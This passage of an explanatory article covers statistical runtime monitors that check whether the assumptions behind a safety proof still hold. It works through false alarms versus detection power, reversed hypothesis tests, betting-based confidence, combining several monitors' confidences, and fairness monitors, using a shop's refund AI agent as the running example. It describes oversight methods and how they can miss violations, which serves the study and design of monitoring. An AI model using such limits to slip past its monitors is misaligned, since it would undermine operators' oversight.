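where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the loop. With p_min = 1% and m = 299, the confidence is about 20. Without a lower limit on the transition probabilities, the exit could be arbitrarily rare, and the confidence would stay at 1 however long the run.

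Logical assumptions can support verdicts that are certain. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes how to monitor systems with missing or imprecise readings. In one of its examples, the total of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. If the first reading is missing but can't be above 5, and the next two are 4 and 5, the total is at most 14 and the rule certainly holds. If the missing reading were at most 5 only 99% of the time, the verdict could be wrong up to 1% of the time.

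### The error that α doesn't limit

A missed violation leads people to trust a proof that no longer applies, and a late alarm does the same during the detection delay. A false alarm doesn't create this risk, but it withdraws a correct verdict, which can be expensive because the shop may stop a good agent. The false-alarm probability α doesn't measure the risk of misplaced trust, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has α = 0 and gives no protection.

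Suppose the proof shows that refunds exceed the monthly budget with probability at most 2% if its assumption holds. There is a 1% chance that the assumption is false, and the monitor has 90% power, which here means that it detects 90% of violations in time. The probability that the shop exceeds its budget without an alarm is then at most

2% + 1% × 10% = 2.1%.

This calculation uses the monitor's power but not α. The power is usually less certain than α because it depends on how the assumption fails.

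If α is 5%, most of this monitor's alarms may be false. Among 10,000 such deployments, 100 violate the assumption, and 90 of these trigger an alarm. Of the other 9,900, up to 495 trigger a false alarm. At that limit, only 90 of 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Among the 9,415 deployments without an alarm, 10 violate the assumption, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a violation from 1% to about 0.1%. With 40% power, the probability would fall only to about 0.6%.

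These figures depend heavily on the prior probability of a violation. If it were 20% instead of 1%, about 82% of alarms would be correct, but 2.6% of the deployments that raised no alarm would contain a violation.

### Reversing the hypotheses

The shop can limit the risk of a wrong favourable verdict without knowing the prior probability by making the violation, a failure rate of at least 1%, its null hypothesis. If tasks are independent and the rate is exactly 1%, the probability of n tasks without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. At higher rates, the probability is lower. After 299 tasks without a failure, the shop can therefore reject a constant rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. It needs 473 tasks if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

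Agents that meet the promised limit often fail this test. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time.

The shop also has to choose the 299 tasks beforehand. If it waits for 299 successes in a row anywhere in the record, an agent that fails on 2% of tasks will produce such a run after about 21,000 tasks on average.

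Betting removes this restriction. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and bets on a failure rate of 0.2% against 1%, so that each success multiplies her money by 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.008 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever the failure rate is 1% or more, so Ville's inequality applies. She reaches 20 after 373 tasks without a failure, and each failure adds about 200 tasks. If she instead bets that there will be no failures at all, she reaches 20 at task 299, but a single failure leaves her with nothing.

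The result of the 299-task test describes only those tasks. If they are independent but the failure rate varies, 299 successes exclude an average rate of 1% or more over the whole period, but not a recent rise. If the rate jumped to 10% for the last 20 tasks, the agent would still complete all 20 successfully 12% of the time.

The record also can't rule out a change at task 300, for example if the supplier replaces the model that night. To apply the result to the next task, the shop has to assume that the failure rate stays the same. This is another behavioural assumption, and a monitor can check it only as new tasks come in.

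### Checking several assumptions

Suppose the proof relies on five assumptions, each with its own monitor and a false-alarm probability of 1%. If all five assumptions are true, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% by the union bound, however the monitors depend on one another. If the monitors were independent, the chance would be at most 4.9%, which is only slightly lower. Testing each assumption at 1% instead of 5% takes about 50% longer, because each gambler has to reach 100 instead of 20.

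The error probabilities of reversed tests don't add up when the tests are combined. Suppose the shop relies on the proof only after five such tests, each with an error probability of 1%, have all supported their assumptions. If one of the assumptions is false, the joint verdict can be wrong only if that assumption's test makes an error, so the joint error probability is at most 1%, not 5%. However, five tests are less likely to all support their assumptions than one test is. If each does so 90% of the time and they are independent, all five do so only 59% of the time.

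### Combining confidence in the assumptions

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) uses monitors that each estimate the probability that an assumption holds, instead of raising an alarm. A formula combines these estimates into confidence that the proof applies. The estimates need to be calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where its monitor reports 80%.

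If two monitors give probabilities of 90% and 80% that their assumptions hold, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives 72%. This is right if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Without independence, the probability that both assumptions hold could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The lower figure is the union bound again, since the assumptions fail with probabilities of 10% and 20%.

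Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error of the product. If the two monitors' own calibration errors never exceed e₁ and e₂, and their reports have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the limit is the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of 5 percentage points and standard deviations of 0.2, this comes to about 14 percentage points.

The theorem has three main conditions. The assumptions must be independent of each other once the combined confidence is known. The combined confidence must add no information about an assumption beyond what its own monitor provides. Knowing the combined confidence must not make either monitor's reports more variable. The researchers found that the last condition held in all their experiments, but they say it is difficult to prove.

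The operator wants to know whether the system will be safe. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. If the combined confidence overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e. It can understate the probability of safety by much more, because a system may remain safe after an assumption fails. The limit on the average error in predicting safety therefore includes extra terms for safe behaviour that the model or its assumptions leave out.

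The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One assumption covered the car's starting position and sensor noise, and the other covered its motion, including the steepness of the hill. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Its two assumptions covered its position and heading, and its motion. A stuck fin disrupted the vehicle's motion in about a third of runs. When the assumptions did not hold, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time.

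The table shows how well each method predicted these outcomes. The average error is the typical gap between reported confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes. The largest overstatement is the worst overconfidence across ten ranges of reported confidence, and a negative value means the method was not overconfident in any of them.

| Method | Car: average error | Car: largest overstatement | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: largest overstatement |
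| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Square of the product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The product did much better than the weighted average, as the theory predicted. It was also better than either monitor alone at ranking safe outcomes above unsafe ones, with an AUC of 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the vehicle. Logistic regression was the best calibrated overall, but it needs data from both monitors on the same runs. The other methods let engineers develop each monitor separately.

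An overstatement of 0.18 is still large for a safety system, since a reported 95% could mean 77%. The researchers also calibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence, which eliminated the product's overstatement for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because the second monitor's highest-confidence reports had become less reliable.

Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a monitor reports 50% confidence that the vehicle's fins work, and this is correct in tests where a third of runs have a stuck fin. If only 1% of real missions have a stuck fin, the same evidence should give 98% confidence. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a monitor calibrated for a 1% rate of stuck fins would report 98% confidence when the real rate is a third and the correct figure is 50%.

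Later monitors, such as the one Kurečka and colleagues built for transition probabilities, avoid this problem because their false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how common violations are. But they don't give the operator an estimate of how probable a violation is.

### Verdicts with an error bound and a confidence level

A monitor can also report a range for the quantity of interest. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for systems that make decisions about people, such as a bank's lending software. After each decision, the monitor gives an interval for a measure of fairness and a confidence level.

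One such measure is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan. Suppose the monitor estimates one group's approval rate at 60% to 66% and the other's at 55% to 62%, each with 97.5% confidence. By the union bound, the difference is then between −2 and 11 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the bank's policy allows a gap of up to 5 points, this interval is still too wide to show whether the bank complies. An interval from 1 to 4 points would support the conclusion that it does, and one from 6 to 10 points would support the conclusion that it doesn't.

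Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor uniformly sound if its intervals form a confidence sequence, like the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the bank can act on any interval it chooses. A pointwise sound monitor gives ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only at a time chosen beforehand.

Uniform soundness requires wider intervals than pointwise soundness. When the monitor observes only part of the system's state, its intervals also depend on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. For the frequency of a yes-or-no event with a mixing time of 10 steps, after 10,000 observations the pointwise interval extends 13 percentage points to either side of the estimate, and the uniform interval extends 32.

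The monitor can't estimate the mixing time from the data, so the operator has to supply an upper limit. If this limit is too low, the intervals may be too narrow. The guarantee also assumes that the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour. Henzinger and colleagues need fewer assumptions and get tighter intervals when the monitor has access to the full state and the fairness measure depends only on transition probabilities.

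### What to report before and after an alarm

Suppose the refund agent is promised to fail on at most 1% of tasks. The shop decides in advance to check 1,000 tasks, the agent fails on 6, and the monitor raises no alarm. The observed failure rate is 0.6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%. The monitor can report that it found no strong evidence against the 1% limit and that, if the tasks are independent, the record excludes a constant failure rate above 1.2% with 95% confidence. It shouldn't report that the agent meets the limit. With 4 failures, the upper bound would be about 0.9%, and the monitor could report with 95% confidence that the agent had met the 1% limit over those tasks.

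Anyone reporting that a monitor raised no alarm should also say which violations it would probably have detected by then. For example, a monitor whose bets assume a 3% failure rate detects that rate much sooner than a rate of 2%, so the absence of an alarm after 1,000 tasks is good evidence against 3% and much weaker evidence against 2%.

After an alarm, the monitor can report that the probability of an alarm was at most 5% if the assumption and the test's own conditions held. This doesn't mean that the assumption is false with 95% probability, as the 15% calculation shows. An alarm also doesn't mean that the agent will exceed its budget. The shop no longer has a reason to rely on the proof, but the proof doesn't cover what happens when its assumption is false.

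The alarm should stand even if the gambler's wealth later falls below 20, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20. To rely on the proof again, the shop needs new evidence, such as a reversed test on tasks done after the repair. If it also restarts the original monitor, it should lower the false-alarm probability each time, for example to 2.5% after this repair and 1.25% after the next. Otherwise, the total chance of a false alarm grows with every restart.
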